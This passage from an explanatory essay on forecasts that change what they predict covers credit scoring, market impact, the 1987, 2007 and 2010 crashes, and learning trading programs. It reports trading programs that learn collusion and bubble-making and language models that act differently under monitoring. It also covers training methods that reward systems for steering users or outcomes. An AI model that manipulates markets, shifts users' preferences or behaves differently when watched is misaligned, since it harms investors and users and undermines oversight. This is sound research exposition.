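|---|---|---|
| Accepted different offers, then paid the same rate | Who accepts an expensive loan | Slightly more default after high offers, but possibly by chance |
| Accepted the same offer, then paid different rates | The effect of the rate itself | Weak: cutting the monthly rate by one point reduced months in arrears by about 3% |
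| Paid the same rate, with or without the promise of cheap future loans | The effect of future terms | 13 to 21% less default with the promise |

The promise of a lower rate on a future loan improved repayment more than a discount on the current one. So if a lender will charge a low-scoring client a high rate on the next loan, that client has less reason to repay this one. A score can therefore affect repayment even if the current rate has no effect.

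The Mexican experiment was larger and lasted longer. A bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent for 26 months from 2007. The new rates applied to old debt as well as new, and since everyone already had the card, no one was choosing whether to accept an offer. About 19 per cent of cardholders charged 45 per cent defaulted, and cutting the rate to 15 per cent reduced this by 2.5 percentage points. Lower rates led people to spend more on the card, but their debts still shrank because less interest accumulated.

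The cut reduced default much less than experts expected. Mexican regulators had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points within 18 months, but the actual reduction was about 1 point. Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over the same length of time. Castellanos and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of the cut and job loss to the amount of money involved, because each 1,000 pesos of lost cash had a similar effect whatever the cause.

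The rate cut had no detectable effect on the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year. Among them, 36 per cent defaulted. Lenders know least about new customers and are most likely to misjudge them, so in Mexico the rate had the least influence on the customers whose scores were probably wrong most often.

### One overpriced loan

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, pays 5 per cent for its own funds and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. To break even, it charges the rate r at which

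(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.05

A borrower with a 10 per cent chance of default should pay 16.7 per cent interest. If the model wrongly predicts a 20 per cent chance, the lender charges 31.25 per cent, or 14.6 points more. In Mexico, each extra point of interest added about 0.083 points to the default rate. At that ratio, the higher rate raises the borrower's chance of default to 11.2 per cent. The lender raised the rate to cover 10 extra points of predicted default, and the increase itself caused 1.2 of them, which is a feedback gain of 0.12.

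Because the gain is so low, retraining soon corrects the error. A model refitted to many such loans would predict a default rate of 11.2 per cent, the lender would charge 18.3 per cent, and the default rate would fall to 10.1 per cent. But the lender has little reason to retrain quickly. At the mistaken rate it collects an average of $1,165 on loans that cost it $1,050, so it profits from the error until a competitor with a better model offers these borrowers a lower rate.

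The loop would be stronger under some other estimates of how interest rates affect default. Economists often express this effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in default when the interest rate rises by 1 per cent of its present level. Castellanos and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.20 and compare it with earlier estimates ranging from 0.01 to 2.2. At an elasticity of 1.8, predicting 11 per cent instead of 10 for the borrower in the example would raise actual default to about 11.4 per cent. The gain would be above one, so retraining would make the error worse.

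That calculation extrapolates too far from the evidence, though. The figure of 1.8 comes from a Mexican microlender with a default rate below 1 per cent, where the same proportional increase would add little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The Mexican card experiment provides better evidence about borrowers who default often, and it suggests that the feedback loop is weak.

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might avoid the problem by predicting each applicant's risk at a given interest rate, then looking for a rate that covers the default expected at that rate. The lender's own records would help only if similar borrowers had paid different rates, as they did in the two experiments.

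### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender sees repayment only from the people it approves, so its mistakes can persist. If its model overestimates the risk of freelancers and it rejects them all, it never gets the repayment data that would correct the estimate.

Underestimates of default risk don't last as long as overestimates. If the model predicts a 5 per cent default rate for a group that actually defaults at 20 per cent, the lender approves the group, loses money and gets the data to correct the model. Retraining therefore tends to remove errors that favour applicants and preserve those that exclude them.

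A lender that approves only some applicants can also misjudge the risk of lending to the rest. Suppose 1,000 freelancers apply, and a loan officer approves only the 200 with large savings, which the lender's model does not record. Of these, 4 per cent default. Of the other 800, 25 per cent would have defaulted, so the default rate for all 1,000 would have been 20.8 per cent. A model retrained on the approved loans will estimate that 4 per cent of freelancers default. If the lender then replaces the loan officer with the model, it will approve freelancers without large savings as readily as those who have them.

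Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. The simplest method assumes that they would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded features. In this example it gives 4 per cent again, because savings are not recorded. Assuming instead that rejected applicants are twice as risky gives 7.2 per cent overall, which is still far too low. These methods rely on assumptions that the lender cannot check against its own records.

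Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, can supply some evidence. If one lender rejected a freelancer and another approved them, the bureau's records may show whether the freelancer repaid the loan. But the second lender may have had its own reasons for approving that person, and may have charged a different rate. The records also don't help if every lender rejects the same people.

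Randomised approvals provide evidence without these assumptions. If the lender approves a random 5 per cent of the 800 rejected freelancers, it makes 40 extra loans, of which about 10 default. Each loan stands for 20 applicants, so the lender can estimate that about 200 of the 800 would have defaulted. With so few loans, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 per cent. At an interest rate of 16.7 per cent, the test would cost the lender about $7,000. Testing only applicants just below the cut-off would cost less, since loans to them come closer to breaking even, but it would reveal less about the other rejected applicants.

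The two interest-rate experiments also don't show how a high rate would affect people whom lenders normally turn away. Karlan and Zinman's lender rejected half of its new applicants and sent the experimental offers to past clients who had repaid well. The Mexican bank included only cardholders who had made at least the minimum payment in each of the previous six months.

People who default also drop out of the records. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting on the Mexican card lowered the chance of getting a new formal loan within a year by 65 percentage points. Cardholders who defaulted typically got no other credit card for at least four years. Someone who defaulted because of a temporary job loss would have had little opportunity to show lenders that the trouble was over.

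### Borrowers who respond to the score

People who know what raises a credit score may change their behaviour to improve theirs, and some of these changes make them safer borrowers. When the Mexican bank doubled the minimum monthly payment for half of the cardholders in its experiment, their default rate rose by 0.8 points at first, probably because the payments strained their budgets. After the experiment, it was about 1 point lower than the other cardholders' rate, possibly because they had built up less debt. A borrower who pays off debt to improve a score may likewise become less likely to default, in which case the higher score correctly reflects a lower risk.

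Other changes improve the score without affecting repayment. The study of models that people try to manipulate is called strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. They tested retraining in a simulation that started from real credit records. Only the applicants' reaction was invented. Suppose a feature has weight w in the score, and changing it by an amount Δ costs the applicant Δ²/(2ε). The applicant gains most by maximising

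wΔ − Δ²/(2ε)

which gives Δ = εw. Doubling a feature's weight therefore doubles the manipulation. Retraining settled down within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was too large, in line with the theorem about retraining. The simulation does not show which of these cases is closer to the behaviour of real borrowers.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, studied how real people respond to decision rules. They ran a field experiment in Kenya, where digital lenders use phone data to judge people with little or no credit history. Participants in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Each week the app invited them to a challenge in which a decision rule judged them by their phone use. Some rules came from ordinary machine learning, and others were designed to account for manipulation.

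The second kind of rule accounts for how hard each behaviour is to change. Suppose that changing a behaviour by Δ takes effort cΔ²/2, and that the rule gives the behaviour a weight of w. People then change it by w/c, which raises their scores by w²/c. With a weight of 3, an easily changed behaviour (c = 1) raises the score by 9 points, while a hard one (c = 9) raises it by only 1. If everyone gained the same 9 points, the lender could subtract them. The harm comes from differences in who knows the rule and who has the means to exploit it, because these get mixed up with the differences the lender wants to measure. A lender that anticipates manipulation therefore gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, even if they were the best predictors in the original data.

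In the experiment, the rules that accounted for manipulation performed better than the ordinary ones. Björkegren and colleagues designed them to remain accurate when people know exactly how they work, so a lender using this method would have less need to keep its score secret. The work, which they renamed *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), is good evidence that people manipulate such rules and that designers can plan for it. It is weaker evidence about lending, because the experiment used weekly challenges rather than loans that people had to repay.

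### Lenders who stopped checking

Lenders can also respond to a score. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) issued in the United States between 1997 and 2006. Lenders securitised many of these loans, selling them to investors who received the borrowers' payments and bore the losses. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30 per cent in 1997 to almost 85 per cent in 2006.

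Investors priced these loans using facts they could check, such as the borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They could not check what Rajan and colleagues call soft information, such as a loan officer learning in an interview that the applicant might soon lose a job. A lender that kept its loans had good reason to collect this information, because it would bear the loss if the applicant defaulted. But if it planned to sell the loan, it would be spending money on information that investors would not pay more for and that might prevent the sale.

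The same FICO score came to describe a different group of borrowers. In 1999, a borrower with a score of 600 had often passed a loan officer's checks as well, but by 2006 many borrowers with that score had not. A model fitted to the earlier loans reflected how screened borrowers repay.

Interest rates provide indirect evidence that lenders stopped using soft information. The FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, especially at low scores, where a loan officer's extra knowledge would have mattered most.

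Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. The model underpredicted defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, while the model predicted about 6 per cent. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores or small deposits. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation of income, where soft information matters more. As a check, the researchers predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000 using models fitted to the years before, and the average error was close to zero.

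Retraining helped, but not enough. The table shows by how many percentage points actual default exceeded the average prediction.

| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted, with later house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The model in the last column uses the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster had. Falling prices, an outside change, account for roughly half of the refitted model's error in those two years. Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, whom Rajan and colleagues cite, suggest that people in the market could have foreseen how strongly foreclosures would respond to falling prices, but not the fall itself. Falling prices do not explain the errors for loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising.

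False data were another possible cause. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that sellers had misstated the borrower's stake in the house for 7 to 14 per cent of loans, and that these loans defaulted 70 per cent more often than similar ones. Even at 14 per cent of loans, this would raise the overall default rate by only about a tenth, for example from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent, so it could explain little of the gap in 2004. Lenders may have misstated other facts, though.

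*Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017) suggests that the problem may have been the making and selling of visibly riskier loans rather than securitisation itself. That could explain much of the rise in defaults, but it explains less fully why the model failed, because the model already accounted for risks such as low scores and missing documents.

The strongest evidence that outside changes can make default models less accurate comes from Kiefer and Mayock, who studied mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016. Their models quickly lost accuracy on later loans even after 2008, when sales of mortgages to private investors had almost stopped. They argue that the link between a borrower's features and later events such as job loss changes with the economy. Default models can therefore fail even if lenders screen applicants as carefully as before. But lenders'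 behaviour may still have mattered before 2007, since a weaker economy alone would not easily explain why interest rates came to depend so heavily on facts that investors could see.

The subprime failure probably came partly from the default models' influence on lenders and partly from outside changes. Securitisation grew partly because investors wanted more bonds to buy, which had little to do with the models. But the models helped to determine which information lenders stopped collecting. Rajan and colleagues (2015) describe lenders responding strategically to how investors judged loans, by choosing those that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors even when their unreported characteristics were worse. The size of this response remains uncertain because the researchers had no figures on how much each lender securitised and had to compare whole years, in which many other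 things changed.

### Machine-learned scores and automated valuations

More flexible models do not necessarily stay accurate for longer. Kiefer and Mayock compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both kinds of model quickly became worse at predicting the outcomes of later loans. Training on a mixture of good and bad economic years generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on random forests. A flexible model can find more patterns in past loans, but some of those patterns may depend on economic conditions or screening practices that later change.

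Lenders may also feed one model's output into another. In 2019 American regulators raised the limit on home loans made without a full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. Lenders must still estimate the house's value, and often use an automated valuation model. Suppose someone borrows $380,000 against a house worth $400,000, or 95 per cent of its value. If the valuation is 5 per cent too high, the loan appears to be only 90.5 per cent of the value, and the default model may treat the borrower as safer. If the lender therefore approves a purchase at the inflated price, the sale becomes evidence for the next valuation. A credit model can thus help spread valuation errors, even if interest rates have little effect on default.

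## Trading models and the prices they move

A fund that buys shares because its model expects them to rise affects their price within seconds, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether its interest rate affected repayment. The fund's first purchases use up the cheapest offers, so it pays more for the later ones. Zillow may have moved house prices in the same way, but researchers can measure this price impact far more precisely in shares.

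Large investors try to limit their price impact by splitting an order into many small ones, which they place over hours or days. The impact of the whole order still grows roughly with the square root of its size. Earlier studies reviewed in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) typically found this pattern, which traders usually write as

impact = c × σ × √(Q / V)

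Under the square-root law, an order moves the price by about cσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume, σ is how much the price typically moves in a day, and c is a constant. An order four times as large therefore has only twice the impact. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, puts c at 0.69 for Apple's shares, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.

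Suppose $1 billion of a company's shares trade each day, the price typically moves by 2 per cent a day, and the impact coefficient c is 0.69. A fund correctly forecasts that the price will be 0.2 per cent higher tomorrow, after the impact of its own buying has worn off. As the fund buys, the price rises with the square root of the amount bought, so on average the fund overpays by two-thirds of the final impact.

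| Size of order | Final impact | Average overpayment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.04% | 0.03% | $1,700 |
| $10 million | 0.14% | 0.09% | $10,800 |
| $21 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $14,000 |
| $47 million | 0.30% | 0.20% | about $0 |
| $80 million | 0.39% | 0.26% | −$48,000 |

The fund does best if it stops buying once its own orders have pushed the price up to the forecast. If it buys more than $47 million, it loses money even though the forecast is right. With the lower value of c, it would break even at about $195 million, but that is almost a fifth of the day's volume. According to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), the rule holds for orders that are a small share of volume and are executed neither very fast nor very slowly.

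A buy order of $21 million itself raises the price by 0.2 per cent, so it would seem to confirm even a worthless forecast of a rise, like the house-buying firm's purchases.

Another explanation for the square-root pattern is that large buyers tend to be well informed, so the price would have risen without them. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) tests this with data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Shuffling the traders' identities produced artificial large orders that nobody had planned. These had the same impact as the real ones, which suggests that impact comes mainly from the mechanics of trading.

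A small order can seem to have a large impact if other funds are trading in the same direction. *Co-impact* (2018) uses this to explain why the square-root rule fails for very small orders. In the example, a fund that buys $1 million of shares should raise the price by 0.04 per cent. If other funds with the same forecast buy another $39 million at the same time, the price rises by 0.28 per cent.

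### Predictors that fade after publication

When enough investors trade on a forecast, they can remove the profit from trading on it. Finance researchers have published many characteristics that predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined what happens to these predictors after publication. McLean told Fortune (2012) that readers trade on a published strategy, which brings prices closer to what the shares are worth and makes the strategy less profitable.

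A predictor might also weaken because its original success was luck. Researchers who test hundreds of characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by chance. To separate the two explanations, McLean and Pontiff divided each predictor's history into the years the original researchers had studied, the years between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication. Predictive power that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, while most readers can respond only after publication.

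*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) covers 97 predictors of stock returns. Compared with the original study periods, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1 per cent a month would have earned 0.74 per cent and then 0.42 per cent. McLean and Pontiff attribute the second drop to readers trading on the research. They treat the first drop as an upper limit on how much luck had inflated the original results, because some investors may have seen drafts and traded on them before publication.

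Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later followed 241 predictors in 39 countries and found that the profits from trading on them declined reliably after publication only in the United States. This finding counts against luck as the main explanation, because a lucky result should fade everywhere. It fits the idea that investors remove these profits where trading is cheap and easy.

Trading on a model moves prices towards the values the model implies, as it did with option prices and the Black-Scholes formula. But trading on a forecast of high future returns makes the forecast wrong for later investors, because the price has already risen by the time they buy.

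### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Some trading rules sell when a price falls, which can make it fall further. In the 1980s many American pension funds used portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses by selling stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. These sales could themselves lower the market level that the rule used as its input.

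On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. The market had already fallen 10 per cent over the previous three trading days. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady reported in 1988 that this earlier fall had called for at least $12 billion of sales under portfolio insurance rules, which required funds to sell as prices fell. The funds had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. They sold heavily on Monday, including about $4 billion of futures, and other traders who expected this sold ahead of them.

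Economists disagree about how much of the crash portfolio insurers caused by selling into a falling market. The loop could have sustained itself only if the $12 billion of sales had lowered prices by another 10 per cent. American shares were then worth around $3 trillion, so these sales were only about 0.4 per cent of the market. Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that 19 of 23 national stock markets had fallen by more than 20 per cent in October 1987, although few had much portfolio insurance.

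In 1990, Hayne Leland, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, and Gerard Gennotte proposed a model in which fairly small sales can cause a crash. Other investors cannot tell that the sales follow a rule and mistake them for a sign of bad news, so they refuse to buy until prices are much lower. The effect is far smaller if the insurers announce their sales in advance. The model shows that portfolio insurance could have caused a crash in one country, but it does not explain why so many other markets fell.

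### The crowded funds of August 2007

Many of the computer-driven ("quant") funds that lost money in August 2007 had built similar portfolios from similar data, although they did not share a rule. They bought shares that their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive, which was supposed to protect them from movements in the whole market. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of this kind, which buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best.

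The strategy lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 per cent on Wednesday and 2.86 per cent on Thursday. It gained 5.92 per cent on Friday and ended the week down only 0.43 per cent. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the first losses.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Selling the shares it owned lowered their prices, and buying back the shares it had bet against raised theirs. Funds with similar positions lost money and cut those positions, which caused further losses. Their risk models treated the losses as information about the market, although the funds' own trades were causing them.

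Borrowing strengthened the feedback between trades and prices. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 0.57 per cent in 1998 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, partly because of competition. To match its 1998 return, a fund would have had to borrow to hold positions more than four times as large, which would have turned the three-day loss of 6.85 per cent into one of 30 per cent.

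The pattern of losses and the rebound are well established, but the cause is less certain. Khandani and Lo (2008) returned to the episode using records of individual trades. They concluded that funds had been selling since July and that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, began to withdraw on 8 August. But they had no access to the funds' own records and called their hypotheses speculative. In 2007 they had believed that people inside the industry already knew what had happened, but by 2008 they no longer did.

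### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss. American regulators traced the trigger to an investment firm's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, as a hedge. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and that the press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed.

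The firm's algorithm set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200, the regulators found. The algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

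Suppose unrelated trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands only once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands six times within a minute, they settle at about 1,960. The algorithm's sales would keep accelerating by themselves only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times within a minute.

The exchange operator, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on this order. In a statement quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said that the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was running. The 9 per cent figure is a weak defence, because the algorithm's rule would have kept its share near that level however fast it sold. The 1.3 per cent figure is a stronger one, because the square-root rule predicts a fall of only about 0.16 per cent for an order of that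 size, using Apple's value of c and assuming typical daily movements of 2 per cent. The E-mini fell by more than 5 per cent in less than five minutes.

The order could have caused such a fall only if buyers were unusually scarce. The market was already under stress that day because of the European debt crisis (CNNMoney, 2010). Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, which CME Group (2010) says gave traders time to enter new orders. This suggests that buyers had withdrawn only briefly.

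In 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reports that an American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, believed he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea did not establish how much the orders had contributed to the crash.

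### Trading programs that learn to hold back

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that instead learn by trial and error. They use Q-learning, the same method as the pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts.

Traders with private information can gain by colluding to trade less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its price, and every share they buy raises the price by 1 cent. If they compete, each buys 40 shares, the price rises by 80 cents, and each earns $16. If they collude and each buys only 30, the price rises by 60 cents and each earns $18. But if one of them secretly buys 45 instead, that trader earns $20.25 and the other earns $13.50. Collusion also leaves the price less accurate, 60 cents below the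 true value instead of 40.

In the main experiments, two programs traded repeatedly in a simulated market. Each received the asset's true value, while "noise traders" bought and sold at random and a market maker set the price. The programs chose among 15 order sizes and stored only the previous round's price and value. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each version of the market, stopping each one only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Average profits were above the competitive level at every level of noise tested, and were highest when noise was very low or very high.

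When there was little noise, each program could detect from the price whether the other had traded too much. An unusually large price movement led both to trade aggressively for a while, so neither could profit by trading too much. This worked only if the market also had many investors who ignored news about the asset's value.

When there was a lot of noise, the programs traded cautiously because they had learned badly. If a large order lost a lot of money by chance, the program sometimes scored that order so low that it rarely tried it again. If a large order did well by chance, the program repeated it until the score became realistic. Large orders therefore ended up with scores that were too low. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", a form of the incomplete learning that can trap a single seller at a poor price.

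Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves say that the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues also accept that the result of bad learning might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. But the harm occurred whether or not the behavior counts as collusion, since prices were less accurate and the market was less able to absorb orders in both cases.

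It is harder to know whether this happens in real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during New York trading hours, that would take from about three and a half years to more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. But these programs, like the pricing programs, might have to relearn how to collude with an unfamiliar rival.

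### Programs that plan ahead

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the same researchers let the programs anticipate how their trades would affect later prices. They also added positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $101. The planning programs buy until the price reaches $102, the feedback investors see the rise and buy until it reaches $104, and the programs sell to them before it returns to $101. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the planning programs learned to create this kind of bubble together without communicating, while the simpler programs had not.

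Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. When the share costs $104, each program would gain by selling before the other. If one sells so early that no large bubble forms, the other can do little to punish it. The programs overcame both problems by basing their trades on past prices, and they made the market much less stable when feedback trading was strong.

Goldstein argues that experiments on programs are more reliable than experiments on people, because a program does not detect whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of Q-learning programs, but it may not be true of language models. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, cites tests in which some language models changed their behaviour when there were signs of monitoring. Even with Q-learning, the simulated market could differ from a real one in ways that matter.

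### Language models as traders and advisers

Language models may be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A trader who ignores the clue to follow the others is herding. The models relied on their own clues more than people had, but they herded when the instructions led them to maximise profit and herding was the best way to do it.

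The experiment gives each trader a separate clue, but real investors who use the same model may not have separate information. If thousands of them ask the model about the same news, they may all get the same advice and trade together without imitating anyone. This would affect prices in the same way as herding.

Researchers can use ChatGPT's outages to measure how much such advice affects trading, because the service usually fails for reasons unrelated to the stock market. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume fell during outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Price impact and the gap between buying and selling prices also fell, which suggests that some of the missing traders had been well informed. They also found early evidence that share prices became more informative in the long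 run where investors relied more on such tools. These findings show that language models already affect trading, but they don't show that users all trade in the same direction.

### Regulators' concerns and the case for algorithms

Financial regulators mostly describe these dangers as possible rather than observed. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

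In 2026, Goldstein told a European Central Bank forum that regulators may need to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent when they look for collusion. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium that year, Brunnermeier proposed keeping some markets separate so that people could still trade if AI agents made the others unreliable. He considers circuit breakers, such as the five-second pause in 2010, "partly an illusion" in markets dominated by agents that people cannot understand. But he describes this as an extreme scenario and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh its risks.

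The evidence that older trading algorithms help markets is stronger, because it comes from real trading. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its published prices automatically, starting at different times for different shares, which made algorithmic trading easier. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered start in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares and made the published prices more informative.

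High-frequency traders seem to correct more pricing errors than they create. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that these traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary ones, even on very volatile days. In a study of 42 stock markets, Boehmer, Fong and Wu found that algorithmic trading made trading cheaper and prices more accurate on average, but also increased short-term volatility.

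These averages are compatible with the episodes of 2007 and 2010, since a market can be cheaper to trade in on most days and still lose its buyers on a few. The averages also come from a period when people wrote most of the algorithms' rules, so they are weak evidence about programs that learn their own strategies.

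## Whether accurate forecasting rewards steering the outcome

The house-buying firm in the opening example moved prices by accident. Its software fitted each new model to recent sales, and that process did not favour models that pushed prices one way or another. A system that scores better when it moves the market is more worrying, because making it better at its job could also make it move the market more. The argument that an ordinary forecasting system could be like this has four premises:

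1. The system's score depends on the accuracy of its forecasts.
2. Its forecasts affect what happens.
3. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others.
4. Its training lets it gain from bringing about the easier ones.

Firms generally train models of prices, demand or default to be accurate, but they may also consider profit when choosing which models to keep. The programs that learned to keep prices high were designed to maximise profit, so their reward for influencing the market was higher profit rather than a more accurate forecast.

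Forecasts vary widely in how much they affect outcomes. The feedback gain was about 0.75 for an error shared by many of Zillow's estimates, but only 0.12 in the overpriced loan example. A firm with little performative power gains little by steering the outcome.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than others, which is why the best model of the reacting coin exaggerated the odds. House prices would also be easier to predict if buyers and sellers always settled on the published estimate.

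The premise about training is the most doubtful. Plain retraining does not reward a model for changing the data, but other ways of training or selecting models may.

### Training methods that reward steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news service that predicts what its readers will click. The service can become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive to change the readers "hidden" if the system does not act on it. They built two small tests to find out which training methods lead a system to act on it.

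In one test, a program repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for B, A will be zero in the next round. The program fails the test if it always forecasts just over 0.5 for B. If A and B normally each have a variance of 1, doing so reduces the total squared error for both numbers from an average of 2 per round to about 1.25.

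In the other test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting instead of cooperating raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests, but those trained with population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that had given up some accuracy earlier could face an easier task by the time the copies were compared, and so survive. Even without a population, Q-learning failed the game in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the program seldom changed its move, cooperation usually followed cooperation,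 which made it look more rewarding than it was.

A property website could create the same problem unintentionally. Suppose it uses a different valuation model in each city and every year replaces the least accurate models with copies of the most accurate. A model whose earlier estimates had made local prices more uniform would tend to survive.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that any change it makes benefits another program. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The website could similarly rotate its models between cities. A model would then stop benefiting from its influence on later sales, but would still benefit from its influence on the sale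 it is forecasting.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the articles visited less. Population-based training made the service accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. The extra change appeared only in programs with an accuracy above 60 per cent. The researchers had built these reactions into the simulation, so it shows that a training method can strengthen such an effect but not that real news services have one.

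This was an early result from very simple programs, and later work has mostly developed the theory and possible remedies. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that systems trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They propose estimating these shifts from past records before launch, and penalising those that go too far beyond how users' preferences would have changed anyway.

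*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways that steering could arise. A system might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition between firms might favour systems that steer. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer once it is in use and can affect the outcome. None of these requires a designer to intend steering, but Hudson presents them as possibilities rather than observations.

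### Choosing among answers that would come true

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a machine that learns to predict anything and is built only to be accurate. Because people act on its predictions, some questions have several answers, any one of which would come true if the machine gave it. A machine that compares these answers by their expected score will choose the one that makes the outcome easiest to predict, even though nobody gave it a preference about the outcome.

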